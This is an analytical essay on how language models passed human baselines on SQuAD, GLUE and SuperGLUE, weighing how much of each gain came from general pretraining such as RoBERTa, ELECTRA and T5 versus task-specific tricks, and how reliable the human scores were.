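Microsoft and Alibaba both announced in January 2018 that their systems had outscored humans. Microsoft's system scored 82.650 EM and Alibaba's 82.440, against a human score of 82.304. The test set has 9,533 questions, so Microsoft's system was ahead by 33 questions and Alibaba's by 13.

Microsoft and Alibaba gave different accounts of who was first. Durusau (2018), in *For Some Definition of “Read” and “Answer”*, quotes a Microsoft post that dates Microsoft's submission to 3 January and Alibaba's to 5 January. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, on Alibaba's news site Alizila, dates Alibaba's score to 11 January, and Alibaba told Bloomberg that its result became final a day before Microsoft's. Both accounts could be accurate if Microsoft counted from submission and Alibaba from the official result.

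Press coverage claimed more than the scores supported. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story, described a quiz of more than 100,000 questions, which is the size of the whole dataset, most of it training material. It gave only the EM scores, so readers could not tell from it that people were still ahead on F1. Luo Si, who led Alibaba's language research, spoke of "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension".

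Two weeks later, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact published *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), which rejected the claim. Its main objections were that the answer always appears word for word in the paragraph and that the human score was never a measure of how well people can read.

### Why the human score was too low

The second objection is a strong one. The human score for SQuAD 1.1 comes from checking one person's answers against other people's, and there are several reasons why this understates people:

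- **A shorter answer key.** If a question has three human answers, the person's answer is compared with two of them and a program's answer with all three. The best match counts, so an extra reference can only help.
- **Little time and pay.** The suggested pace was five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. At $9 an hour, that is six cents per answer.
- **No practice on the answer style.** Programs had the training set to learn it from, but the workers had only the instruction to choose the shortest span that answers the question.
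- **Vague questions.** Full Fact gives an example about the home of the Scottish Parliament, where one person answered "Edinburgh" and two others "Scottish Parliament building". Nobody misread the text, but the score still fell.

People's F1 was 8.9 points higher than their EM, while the difference was 6.2 points for SLQA+ and 5.7 for nlnet. The difference was smaller for the programs because they were better at matching the expected answer boundaries, which is probably also why they passed people on EM first.

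The human score also changed a lot with the method. On the first release, the same procedure gave 90.5 F1 on the development set and 86.8 on the test set. *NewsQA* (2016), a paper about a rival dataset, reports 80.7 from a different procedure. These figures differ by more than the improvement from R-NET in October 2017 to BERT.

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues improved how they measured human performance. They collected an average of 4.8 new answers per question, suggested a minute for each, and took the majority answer. Humans scored 86.9 EM and 89.5 F1 by this method. They wrote that the version 1.1 figure, which was based on a single person's answers, was probably too low. But 7 of the 100 "unanswerable" questions they checked did have an answer. If that rate holds for all the questions labelled unanswerable in the test, a perfect reader would lose about 3.4 points for answering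 them correctly.

### What unanswerable questions changed

Stephen Merity, a language researcher at the software company Salesforce, had said in the Valley News report in January 2018 that the systems could not signal when a paragraph lacked the answer: "It'll always spit you back something." This happens because the output layer's start probabilities add up to 1 across the paragraph, so some word always has the highest probability, however poor the match.

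Five months later, Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three systems that could abstain: a version of BiDAF, and DocQA with and without ELMo. Each estimates the probability that a question has no answer, and abstains if that probability is above a threshold. The researchers trained all three on SQuAD 2.0, including its 43,498 unanswerable training questions. The best one, DocQA with ELMo, scored only 66.3 F1, compared with 85.8 on version 1.1. Abstaining on every question would have scored 48.9.

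The new questions were hard for these systems because a close match was no longer good evidence of an answer. In one paragraph, the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed the rainforest to spread, and the question is "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" A system that matches words will find "extinction" and "rainforest" and answer "dinosaurs". To abstain, it has to recognize that "spread" is the opposite of "decline". In the sample of 100 questions, 20% relied on an opposite like this one and 21% on a swapped name, number or date.

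A further experiment separates this difficulty from abstaining itself. Rajpurkar and colleagues made two mixtures of the old questions and computer-generated unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions came from another paragraph of the same article in the first mixture and from simple word swaps in the second. DocQA with ELMo scored 83.0 F1 on the first and 89.6 on the second, but 67.6 on the development set with human-written questions. The systems could learn to abstain when the clues were easy, but they were much worse at checking whether a sentence that looked right supported the answer.

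### Pretrained models on SQuAD 2.0

Teams made quick progress on the new version even without BERT. By December 2018, the best entry that didn't use it, F-Net, had 78.0 F1. In six months, entries without BERT had closed about half of the 23.2-point gap between DocQA with ELMo and humans. BERT closed another 5.1 points.

RoBERTa closed the rest by July 2019. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept the design of BERT-large and its exercise of guessing hidden words, and changed how they pretrained it. Their development scores on SQuAD 2.0 show where the improvement came from:

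| Pretraining | F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT-large | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa, similar text, about three times as many training sequences | 87.3 |
| The same amount of training, on ten times as much text | 87.7 |
| Three times as long | 88.7 |
| Five times as long | 89.4 |

Most of the 7.6-point gain came in the first step, when the training text was nearly the same as BERT's. In that step, the team trained on more sequences, dropped BERT's second training task (deciding whether one passage follows another), and varied which words were hidden each time. None of these changes was made specifically for SQuAD. For version 2.0, the team added only a small classifier, trained together with the span predictor, that decides whether the question has an answer.

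On the test set, RoBERTa scored 86.8 EM and 89.8 F1. Its F1 was 0.3 points above the human score. Its EM was about level with the human score, which is 86.9 in the 2018 paper and 86.831 on Stanford's leaderboard. By June 2021, the top entry on that leaderboard, an ensemble, had reached 90.9 EM and 93.2 F1.

RoBERTa did this with no question-answering data except SQuAD's own. Most of its top rivals built on BERT or XLNet, another pretrained model, and used extra datasets. The only single-model entry that scored higher, a version of XLNet with an added verifier, reached 87.0 EM and 89.9 F1 and also used outside data.

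BERT's results on version 1.1 suggest that such data added little, since extra training on TriviaQA raised F1 by at most 0.4 points. Devlin and colleagues included it because leaderboard rules let their rivals use any public data. They didn't use TriviaQA for SQuAD 2.0, so it didn't contribute to BERT's 5.1-point lead there.

### The same systems on both versions

Several systems have scores on both tests, which allows a more direct comparison. The table gives F1 for single models. RoBERTa's figures are from the development sets, and BERT's score on version 1.1 includes the TriviaQA step.

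| System | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with a no-answer option | 77.3 | 62.1 | 15.2 |
| DocQA | 81.0 | 62.3 | 18.7 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 | 19.5 |
| SLQA+ | 86.6 | 74.4 | 12.2 |
| BERT-large | 91.8 | 83.1 | 8.7 |
| RoBERTa | 94.6 | 89.4 | 5.2 |
| People | 91.2 | 89.5 | 1.7 |

The fully pretrained models lost less than the others, but adding ELMo to a purpose-built system did not reduce its drop. There is only weak evidence that pretrained parts keep their value better than hand-designed ones when the task changes. On the version 2.0 test set, ELMo kept most of its value, adding 4.0 points to DocQA, while DocQA's lead over BiDAF fell to 0.2 points from 3.7 on the first version. On the version 2.0 development set, however, ELMo added 2.8 points and DocQA led BiDAF by 2.2.

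The results for nlnet are the clearest evidence that beating people on SQuAD 1.1 was a poor guide to performance on version 2.0. Its ensemble was 0.5 F1 points above people on the first version, while its single model was 12.4 points below them on the second. An ensemble would have narrowed that gap, but SLQA+ gained only 2.0 F1 points from one on version 1.1. A team could therefore saturate SQuAD 1.1 with a system designed for it, rather than a model that worked across many tasks, and still be far from human level when some questions had no answer.

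## GLUE: how much of the climb past the human score was general

GLUE averages scores on nine different tasks, so a system built for one reading test could not win on it. This makes GLUE a better test than SQuAD of whether general methods reached the human score. But by mid-2019 the leading entries combined better pretrained networks with methods tailored to particular tasks. The average alone doesn't show how much each contributed, though the teams published enough detail for a rough estimate.

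### From 70 to 88.5 in fifteen months

The best of GLUE's baselines, an ELMo-based system trained on all nine tasks, scored about 70 at the launch in April 2018 (published figures range from 68.9 to 70.5). The table shows later scores, with a separate column for WNLI, the smallest task, because it greatly affects how the overall scores should be interpreted.

| Date | System | GLUE score | WNLI score |
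|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 | 53.4 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 | 65.1 |
| February 2019 | MT-DNN (Microsoft) | 82.7 | 65.1 |
| May 2019 | MT-DNN, later version | 83.9 | 65.1 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| Late July 2019 | RoBERTa | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| | People | 87.1 | 95.9 |

The WNLI scores of 65.1 come from giving the same answer to every question. This accounted for 1.3 points of BERT's 7.7-point lead over GPT.

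*Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019) describes MT-DNN, a version of BERT-large trained on all nine GLUE tasks together, with a copy then fine-tuned for each task. Most tasks improved a little. RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples, rose from 70.1 to 81.4, probably because the model could also learn about inference from MNLI's 393,000 examples. RTE alone accounted for 1.3 of the 2.2 points by which MT-DNN beat BERT, while the score on MNLI's main test set stayed at 86.7.

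In April, *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) reported a score of 83.7 for a version that was also trained to imitate the outputs of other models. By 24 May the score was 83.9. Nangia and Bowman call this version "BigBird".

Then the record rose by 4.5 points in about six weeks, and XLNet's WNLI score accounts for 2.8 of those points. The effect is even clearer in Microsoft's MT-DNN. Between 24 May and 25 July it rose from 83.9 to 87.6, passing the human score, while its MNLI scores did not change. Its WNLI score rose from 65.1 to 89.0, which accounts for 2.7 of the 3.7 points. Without that WNLI gain, MT-DNN would have scored about 84.9, still below the human score.

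### What the human score of 87.1 measures

Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers and used the same procedure for every task:

1. A worker read short instructions and labelled 20 practice examples, with the right answers available at the click of a button. Anyone who got less than 65% right could not continue.
2. The researchers drew 500 random examples from the task's test set, or 145 for WNLI.
3. Five workers labelled each example, and the majority answer counted. For STS-B, where the answer is a similarity score, the researchers took the average.
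4. GLUE's organisers scored the answers privately.

Nangia and Bowman call the result conservative because the workers were not experts and had little practice. They have some direct evidence from CoLA, the grammar task, where the workers scored 66.4 and five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3. If the workers had matched the students, the human average would have been 0.5 points higher.

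The researchers also compared scores on only the examples where all five workers agreed. People scored 93.7 on these and BERT scored 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. On MRPC, one of the paraphrase tasks, people moved from 3.0 F1 points behind BERT to 0.9 ahead. Unclear instructions had probably lowered their score on the full set. But the comparison favours people, because examples on which all five workers agree are mostly ones that people find easy.

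The majority vote, by contrast, raises the human score, because five people voting usually do better than one person, much as an ensemble does better than one model. So 87.1 is a low estimate of what careful, practised people could do, but it may be higher than what one crowdworker would score. It is also imprecise, since a score of 92% on 500 MNLI examples has a standard error of about 1.2 points. XLNet and RoBERTa were 1.3 and 1.4 points ahead on the GLUE average, which is enough to say that they matched these workers, but not much more.

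### RoBERTa kept BERT's design and trained it more

The best evidence for a general method comes from RoBERTa, because its makers, Liu and colleagues, changed BERT's pretraining and left its design alone. Scores rose on GLUE tasks as they had on SQuAD 2.0. These are development scores for single models:

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 13 GB | 86.6 | 93.7 |
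| XLNet, similar text | 13 GB | 88.4 | 94.4 |
| RoBERTa, similar text | 16 GB | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, more text, three times as long | 160 GB | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| RoBERTa, more text, five times as long | 160 GB | 90.2 | 96.4 |

The MNLI score rose by 3.6 points, 2.4 of them before the team added any text. Training on ten times as much text for the same number of steps added only 0.3 points. Training longer on the larger collection added another 0.9.

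The 2.4 points are harder to attribute to any one change in training. In tests on a smaller network, varying the hidden words each time a passage was used lowered the MNLI score by 0.3 points, and larger batches added up to 0.5 with the same amount of computation. Dropping BERT's second training exercise added 0.7. None of these effects is close to 2.4 points. The team concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained", and the threefold increase in training sequences probably accounts for a large part of the gain. The first RoBERTa run in the table took about a day on 1,024 Nvidia V100 processors.

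*ELECTRA* (2020), a separate team's paper about another pretraining exercise, reports a similar result for a BERT-large retrained as a baseline. The retraining used nearly four times the original computation and more text, and left out BERT's second pretraining exercise. The retrained model scored 89.6 on MNLI and 79.5 on RTE, up from 70.4 on RTE for the original. Two teams had now raised BERT's scores by several points without designing anything for GLUE.

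XLNet changed the training exercise. BERT predicts each hidden word separately, so if "New" and "York" are both hidden in "New York is a city", it can't use one to help predict the other. XLNet predicts words one at a time in a random order, so it can use "New" to help predict "York". *XLNet* (2019) compares the two methods on the same text with almost the same training settings, using the best score from three BERT variants on each task. XLNet won on all eight GLUE tasks tested, by an average of 1.7 points. More than half of that average gain came from RTE, where it gained 7.2 points. On MNLI it gained 1.1, less than RoBERTa gained from its new recipe with the old exercise.

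RoBERTa's team chose among recipes partly by comparing scores on two GLUE tasks, MNLI and SST-2, so GLUE did influence the design of this general method. But the team also used scores on SQuAD and a set of English exams from Chinese schools. Scores rose on all of them, so the recipe doesn't seem to have suited only GLUE.

### What teams added for particular tasks

The leaderboard entries had several extra ingredients, which the development scores above do not include.

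GLUE's organisers made QNLI by pairing each SQuAD question with sentences from its paragraph, only one of which holds the answer. A team that knows this can group the pairs by question and pick the most likely sentence. For example, a network might give the right sentence a 40% chance of containing the answer and a wrong sentence 10%. If it judges each sentence separately, it answers "no" to both and gets the first wrong. If it picks the likelier sentence instead, it gets both right.

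In a test by Microsoft's team, the same pretrained BERT scored 90.5 on the development set when it judged pairs separately and 96.1 when it ranked them. The organisers replaced the dataset in January 2019 to remove the shortcut, but teams continued to rank by taking rival sentences from the training set. Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 98.9 on the test set this way, though they wrote that ranking "significantly simplifies the task" and used the ordinary format for their development scores. The organisers later banned ranking.

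**Reworking WNLI.** The sentences in WNLI come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because it was too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. WNLI turns this into an inference question, in which the program has to decide whether the sentence implies, for example, "the trophy was too large".

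Ordinary fine-tuning failed on WNLI, partly because the training set is tiny and partly because of an accident in how the organisers divided the data, which Wang and colleagues describe in the GLUE paper. Sentences from the training set often reappear in the development set with the other noun and the opposite label. A network that memorises the training set can therefore score far below chance on the development set, so a team can't use that score to tell which settings work.

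The way around this came from Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They undid the conversion to an inference task:

1. Match the second sentence against the first to find the pronoun and the noun proposed for it.
2. Use a grammar tool to list the other nouns in the sentence as rivals.
3. Hide the pronoun and let BERT give each noun a probability of filling the gap, which is the exercise BERT practised in pretraining.
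4. Answer "yes" only if the proposed noun comes out on top.

They also trained BERT on other pronoun problems with a special loss, a number that training tries to make small. If *c*₁ is the right noun, *c*₂ the wrong one and *s* the sentence, the loss is

−log P(*c*₁|*s*) + α · max(0, log P(*c*₂|*s*) − log P(*c*₁|*s*) + β)

with α = 20 and β = 0.2. The first part is small when the right noun is likely. The second part is a penalty that applies unless the right noun beats the wrong one by a margin. If BERT gives "trophy" 30% and "suitcase" 20%, the margin is wide enough and the loss is 1.2. If the percentages are the other way round, the loss jumps to 13.7.

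In the new format but without extra training, BERT scored 65.8 on WNLI, about the same as the constant answer. Training on about 1,300 pronoun problems from an older dataset raised the score to 71.9, and adding 2.4 million sentences made automatically from Wikipedia raised it to 74.7. The resulting system was the first reported to beat the constant answer, and it got 14 more of the 146 questions right.

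RoBERTa's team reused the loss and the list of rival nouns, and trained on a reformatted copy of the data, released with SuperGLUE, that marks the pronouns. The method only works with examples where the proposed noun is correct, so they had to leave out more than half of WNLI's training set. RoBERTa still scored 89.0 on WNLI.

For RTE and two other small tasks, RoBERTa's team started from a copy of the model that they had already fine-tuned on MNLI. A similar intermediate step had already raised GPT's RTE score from 56.0 to 69.1 in 2018.

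**Ensembles.** RoBERTa's entry combined five to seven models per task. *ELECTRA*'s team trained 30 per task and combined the best ten.

### Was WNLI solved by the format or by the model?

Neither was enough alone. BERT got 74.7 with the new format and millions of extra examples, and RoBERTa got 89.0 without the extra examples. But the same pretrained network can score very differently depending on how a team sets up the task.

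In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested this on SuperGLUE's version of the task, which uses the same kind of sentences. They compared six set-ups, from the plain one in SuperGLUE's baseline to one like RoBERTa's, with 60 training runs for each. Validation accuracy was 21.1 points higher for RoBERTa and 10.5 points higher for BERT with the RoBERTa-style set-up than with the plain one. Much of the improvement came from letting the network compare several nouns instead of judging one at a time. The researchers consider such gains irrelevant to the task's purpose, since the network's ability to reason has hardly changed. RoBERTa still beat BERT when both used the better set-up.

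Their test results show a smaller effect. An ensemble of the five best RoBERTa models scored 80 with the plain set-up and 86 with RoBERTa's special set-up. They put more weight on the validation results because the test has only 146 questions, although the validation set is even smaller, at 104. If the test figures are closer to the truth, a well-tuned RoBERTa could have got most of the way to 86 without the special set-up.

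It is also unclear how much common sense a high score requires. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) points out that it is hard to check whether a given sentence can be solved from how often words occur together. For the GLUE average, though, the main question is how much of WNLI's rise came from the special format, which could account for anywhere from about one point of the average to all 2.7.

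### Splitting the eight points between BERT and RoBERTa

No team published a breakdown of RoBERTa's 8.0-point lead over BERT, but a rough one can be calculated from their scores. Each task counts for a ninth of the average.

**WNLI** is the simplest part: (89.0 − 65.1) / 9 = 2.7 points.

**QNLI ranking** added about 0.4 or 0.5 points to RoBERTa's GLUE average, depending on the estimate. RoBERTa scored 94.7 on the QNLI development set in the ordinary format and 98.9 on the test set with ranking, which gives (98.9 − 94.7) / 9 ≈ 0.5 points. But this compares a single model on the development set with an ensemble on the test set. After the ban, *ELECTRA* listed RoBERTa with a QNLI test score of 95.4 and an average of 88.1, which gives a better estimate of 0.4 points.

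Without the two techniques, RoBERTa would have scored about 85.4, 1.7 points below the human score. In that sense, it passed the human score because of work on two of the nine tasks.

The effect of **ensembles and starting from MNLI** is harder to estimate, because RoBERTa's team did not publish test scores without them. *ELECTRA*'s team published such scores for their own model, since they thought these tricks "make having clear scientific comparisons more difficult". Their model averaged 90.0 with the tricks and 88.6 without them on the eight tasks other than WNLI, and RTE and CoLA accounted for most of the difference. If RoBERTa gained as much, the tricks added about 1.3 points to its nine-task average.

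| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| WNLI, new format and better model together | 2.7 |
| QNLI ranking | 0.4 |
| Ensembles and starting from MNLI (estimated from ELECTRA) | 1.3 |
| Everything else, mostly pretraining | 3.7 |

The rows add up to 8.1 because of rounding. The development scores provide a check on the last row, because they compare single BERT and RoBERTa models without these extras. RoBERTa leads by an average of 4.9 points over eight tasks, which would add 4.3 points to a nine-task average. So better pretraining accounts for roughly 4 of the 8 points, plus whatever part of the WNLI gain came from it.

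This estimate could be off by half a point or more. Teams choose their settings on the development sets, so scores on those sets tend to be too high. RoBERTa also got up to ten passes through each task's training data during fine-tuning. *ELECTRA* gives three as the usual number before RoBERTa, so a little of the "pretraining" gain may come from longer fine-tuning.

### Would general methods have passed people without the extras?

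The figure of 85.4 makes it look as if they would not have. But it assumes that RoBERTa would have given a constant answer on WNLI, while people keep their 95.9. If WNLI is left out for everyone, the order changes:

| | Nine tasks | Eight tasks, without WNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5 | 82.4 |
| People | 87.1 | 86.0 |
| RoBERTa, as submitted | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa, without QNLI ranking | 88.1 | 88.0 |

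The eight-task comparison, which leaves out WNLI, is the fairer guide to what pretraining had achieved by then. WNLI's plain format seems to have hidden much of what RoBERTa could do with pronouns, so counting the task as a complete failure is misleading. But dropping it also removes the best evidence that people were still ahead at something. WNLI was the hardest task for machines and among the easiest for people, and GLUE's makers had deliberately included tasks with little training data.

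Subtracting 1.4 points for ensembles and for starting from an MNLI-trained model brings RoBERTa's eight-task score to about 86.6, still 0.6 above the human score. The comparison is a little more uncertain because the human QNLI score comes from the original test set and RoBERTa's from the revised one. The revision raised BERT's eight-task average by 0.2 points. Without its extras, RoBERTa was therefore about level with the crowdworkers.

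ELECTRA allows a cleaner comparison because its scores without extras are real test results. The network has about as many parameters as BERT-large and learns by spotting words that a second, smaller network has swapped into a text. The team fine-tuned ten copies for each task and submitted the one that did best on the development set. The "people" column uses the same measures, so its average differs slightly from the average given above.

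| Task | ELECTRA, no extras | People |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 68.1 | 66.4 |
| SST-2 | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| MRPC | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| STS-B | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| QQP | 90.4 | 80.4 |
| MNLI | 90.7 | 92.0 |
| QNLI | 95.5 | 91.2 |
| RTE | 86.1 | 93.6 |
| Average | 88.6 | 86.9 |

By early 2020, a single pretrained network could beat the human average on these eight tasks with only ordinary fine-tuning. The special techniques of 2019 had let systems pass that average some months sooner.

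Part of ELECTRA's lead, however, comes from weaknesses in the human score. Its biggest leads are on MRPC and QQP, the two paraphrase tasks where imprecise instructions seem to have hurt the workers' scores. Without those two tasks, people lead by 88.9 to 88.1. People also stayed ahead on both inference tasks, and far ahead on GLUE's separate diagnostic set. A general method had clearly closed most of the gap, but whether it had overtaken people depends on two tasks whose labels the workers could not easily learn from 20 examples.

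### How much the labelled examples contributed

All these systems also depended on GLUE's training sets. When Nangia and Bowman gave BERT-large fewer training examples, its scores on each task showed where the labels mattered most.

| Task | All examples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 500 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 86.7 | 76.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 92.0 |
| QQP, F1 | 72.1 | 61.0 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 59.5 |
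| CoLA, correlation | 60.5 | 57.6 | 49.0 | 37.2 | 66.4 |
| SST-2, accuracy | 94.9 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 88.1 | 97.8 |
| QNLI, accuracy | 92.7 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 85.7 | 91.2 |
| GLUE average | 80.5 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 68.5 | 87.1 |

Increasing the number of MNLI training examples from 500 to all 393,000 raised BERT's score by 24.9 points. All of RoBERTa's improvements to pretraining together added 3.6 points on the same task. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, since gains are harder to make at higher scores, but they show how far the final scores relied on very large labelled datasets.

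The most telling result is on QQP, where BERT's lead over people disappears between 5,000 and 1,000 training examples. The same happens on MRPC. This supports the view that models led on these tasks because they had seen enough examples to learn how each dataset was labelled.

Performance on QNLI fell much less. Nangia and Bowman suggest this is partly because its sentences come from Wikipedia, which BERT was pretrained on.

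The labelled data therefore mattered a great deal, although most of it was public before GLUE existed. It also helped outside the benchmark, as Microsoft's team found when they tested their GLUE-trained network on SNLI, an inference dataset that isn't part of GLUE. With only 549 SNLI examples, the network scored 82.1 and BERT scored 52.5. With all 549,367 examples, they scored 91.5 and 91.0. Training on MNLI's labels had reduced the number of SNLI labels the network needed.

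Better pretraining could produce some of the same gain as starting from a model already trained on MNLI. On the development sets, BERT scored 86.6 on MNLI and 70.4 on RTE, the small inference task. RoBERTa scored 90.2 and 86.6 without the MNLI start, so the gap between the two tasks shrank from 16.2 points to 3.6. With 2,500 labelled examples, RoBERTa matched on RTE the score BERT had reached on MNLI with 393,000. The match is partly luck, because RTE has two possible answers and MNLI has three. Still, a 16-point gain on a task with so little training data is hard to explain by anything except the pretraining.

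## SuperGLUE: a harder replacement that lasted about twenty months

By spring 2019, models scored so close to humans on GLUE that its makers released SuperGLUE. Within five months, systems closed nearly all of the gap with humans on the new benchmark, mostly through larger networks and better pretraining. They took more than a year to gain the last point.

### Choosing tasks that BERT failed

Wang and colleagues put out a public call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They dropped some because of licences, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. On each of the rest, they tested both BERT and people, and removed any task that was too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. These are some of the tasks they rejected:

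| Rejected task | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences with similar words mean the same? (PAWS-Wiki) | 91.9 | 84.0 |
| Is this question from Quora insincere? | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| Which person does this pronoun refer to? (GAP) | 91.0 | 94.9 |
| Is this search query a well-formed question? | 82.3 | 88.4 |

If SuperGLUE had included PAWS-Wiki, one of its tasks would have been saturated on the day of release. The team considered even a 6-point human lead, as on the search queries, too small.

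Because the tasks were selected this way, BERT's low scores partly reflect weaknesses that BERT happened to have, such as too little pretraining. A better-trained successor could gain quickly without being much better at language in general, so the rise in SuperGLUE scores probably overstates how fast models were improving on typical language tasks.

Eight tasks were left, two of them from GLUE: the small inference task RTE and the pronoun task, which GLUE called WNLI and SuperGLUE calls WSC. To fix the accidental overlap that had made WNLI's development set misleading, the team made sure that no sentence appears in more than one part of the data. They also banned systems from sharing information across test examples, which ruled out the ranking trick that teams had used on QNLI.

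| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a passage yes or no? | 9,427 | 77.4 | 89.0 |
| CB | Does a short text support a claim mentioned in it, contradict it, or neither? | 250 | 79.7 | 97.4 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the cause or effect of a third? | 400 | 70.6 | 100 |
| MultiRC | Which of the listed answers to a question are right? | 5,100 | 47.0 | 66.9 |
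| ReCoRD | Which name fills the gap in a sentence about a news story? | 101,000 | 71.7 | 91.5 |
| RTE | Does sentence two follow from sentence one? | 2,500 | 71.6 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 6,000 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| WSC | Does the pronoun refer to this noun? | 554 | 64.3 | 100 |
| Average | | | 69.0 | 89.8 |

For CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD, which have two measures each, the table gives the average of the two. On WSC, BERT scored slightly below 65.1, the score for always giving the same answer.

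The team also trained BERT on related tasks before fine-tuning it: on MNLI for BoolQ, CB and RTE, and on SWAG for COPA. This raised its average score to 71.5, 18.3 points below the human average. Wang and colleagues expected the gaps to be "challenging to close", and thought significant progress would need substantial new ideas in several areas of machine learning.

### Five months to close most of the gap

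| Date | System | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT with related-task training | 71.5 |
| By October 2019 | RoBERTa | 84.6 |
| October 2019 | T5 | 88.9 |
| December 2020 | DeBERTa, single model | 89.9 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa, ensemble | 90.3 |
| | People | 89.8 |

By October 2019, T5 had closed 17.4 points of the 18.3-point gap to the human baseline. The last 0.9 points took another fourteen months, so the twenty-month figure overstates how durable SuperGLUE was.

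RoBERTa beat BERT by 15.6 points on SuperGLUE but by only 8.0 on GLUE, which fits the suspicion about how the tasks were chosen. However, SuperGLUE also had more room for improvement. RoBERTa gained 50% of the points BERT had missed on SuperGLUE and 41% on GLUE, a much smaller difference.

The AI Index (2021), a yearly report from Stanford, used SuperGLUE as its example of language research advancing faster than its tests. The scores fit that description, but they don't show how much of the rapid progress came from general methods. T5 is the best system for answering that question because its developers published so many comparisons.

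### T5: one format for every task

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020) introduced Google's T5, short for "Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer", in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. T5 takes text as input and gives its answer as text for every task, so it doesn't need a new output layer for each one, as BERT does. For MNLI, the input is the task's name followed by two sentences, such as "I hate pigeons" and "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity", and T5 learns to write "entailment". For GLUE's sentence-similarity task, it writes a number such as "2.6".

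The team built and trained the model in these steps:

1. They took web pages from April 2019 out of Common Crawl, a public archive, and filtered them with simple rules. For example, they kept only lines that ended in punctuation and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. About 750 GB of text was left.
2. They cut short stretches out of this text and trained the network to write the missing words. From "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", they might remove "for inviting" and "last".
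3. They mixed labelled examples into this pretraining. These came from GLUE, SuperGLUE, SQuAD, translation and summarisation.
4. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each GLUE and SuperGLUE task.

The largest T5 has 11 billion parameters, about 32 times as many as BERT-large, and trained on about a trillion tokens, roughly eight times as many as BERT. Four smaller versions trained on the same number of tokens, so comparing them with the largest gives a good estimate of how much size alone raised scores.

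| Parameters | SuperGLUE | COPA | WSC | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 66.9 |
| 220 million | 76.2 | 71.2 | 80.8 | 68.3 |
| 770 million | 82.3 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 69.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 86.4 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 72.1 |
| 11 billion | 88.9 | 94.8 | 93.8 | 76.9 |

Each step up in size makes the network about three and a half to four times larger, but the gain per step shrinks from 12.9 points to 2.5. From the smallest T5 to the largest, the score rose 25.6 points. The improvement was largest on COPA, which has only 400 training examples. The smallest T5 scored below chance there, and the largest scored 95%. As with RoBERTa on RTE, a better pretrained network made up for a shortage of labels.

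Raffel and colleagues also changed one thing at a time in a baseline model with 220 million parameters. They measured the results with validation scores, and the baseline's score had a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs.

| Version of the baseline | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.4 |
| No pretraining | 53.0 |
| Pretraining on labelled tasks only | 65.4 |
| Labelled tasks mixed into pretraining | 71.0 |
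| Four times as many training steps | 74.7 |
| Four times as many parameters | 78.0 |
| Ensemble of four separately trained models | 71.7 |

Pretraining on unlabelled text added 18 points, while mixing in labelled tasks made no clear difference. The mixture included SuperGLUE's own training examples, which could look like a large benchmark-specific advantage, but seeing a task early didn't help. When the team left each task out of the mixture and then fine-tuned on it, the average was 71.7.

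Making the model larger was the best use of extra computation, though design also mattered. The baseline scored 73.9 on SuperGLUE when the team trained it on a trillion tokens, and their other changes to the recipe raised the score to 75.6 for a network of the same size.

### How the systems handled the pronoun task

WSC was the only SuperGLUE task that clearly received special treatment. RoBERTa scored 89.0 on both WSC and WNLI, which each have 146 test items, so both results probably came from the special format used for GLUE.

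T5's team also changed the task, putting asterisks around the pronoun and training the model to write the noun it refers to. For example, given "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because \*they\* feared violence", T5 should write "The city councilmen". If T5's answer matches the proposed noun, the system counts that as "true". Like RoBERTa's team, they could use only the training examples with the right noun, about half of the set. To make up for this, they added about 1,000 pronoun problems from the older dataset that Kocijan and colleagues had used with BERT.

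The new format didn't solve the task by itself. With the same format and added data, the smallest T5 scored 70.5, only 5.4 points above the score for always giving the same answer, while the largest scored 93.8. But the format may have helped at every size. Liu, Huang and colleagues had measured a test gain of about 6 points for RoBERTa from changing the set-up, and 6 points on WSC add 0.75 to the SuperGLUE average. Without a gain of that size, T5 would have been about 1.7 points below people in October 2019, instead of 0.9.

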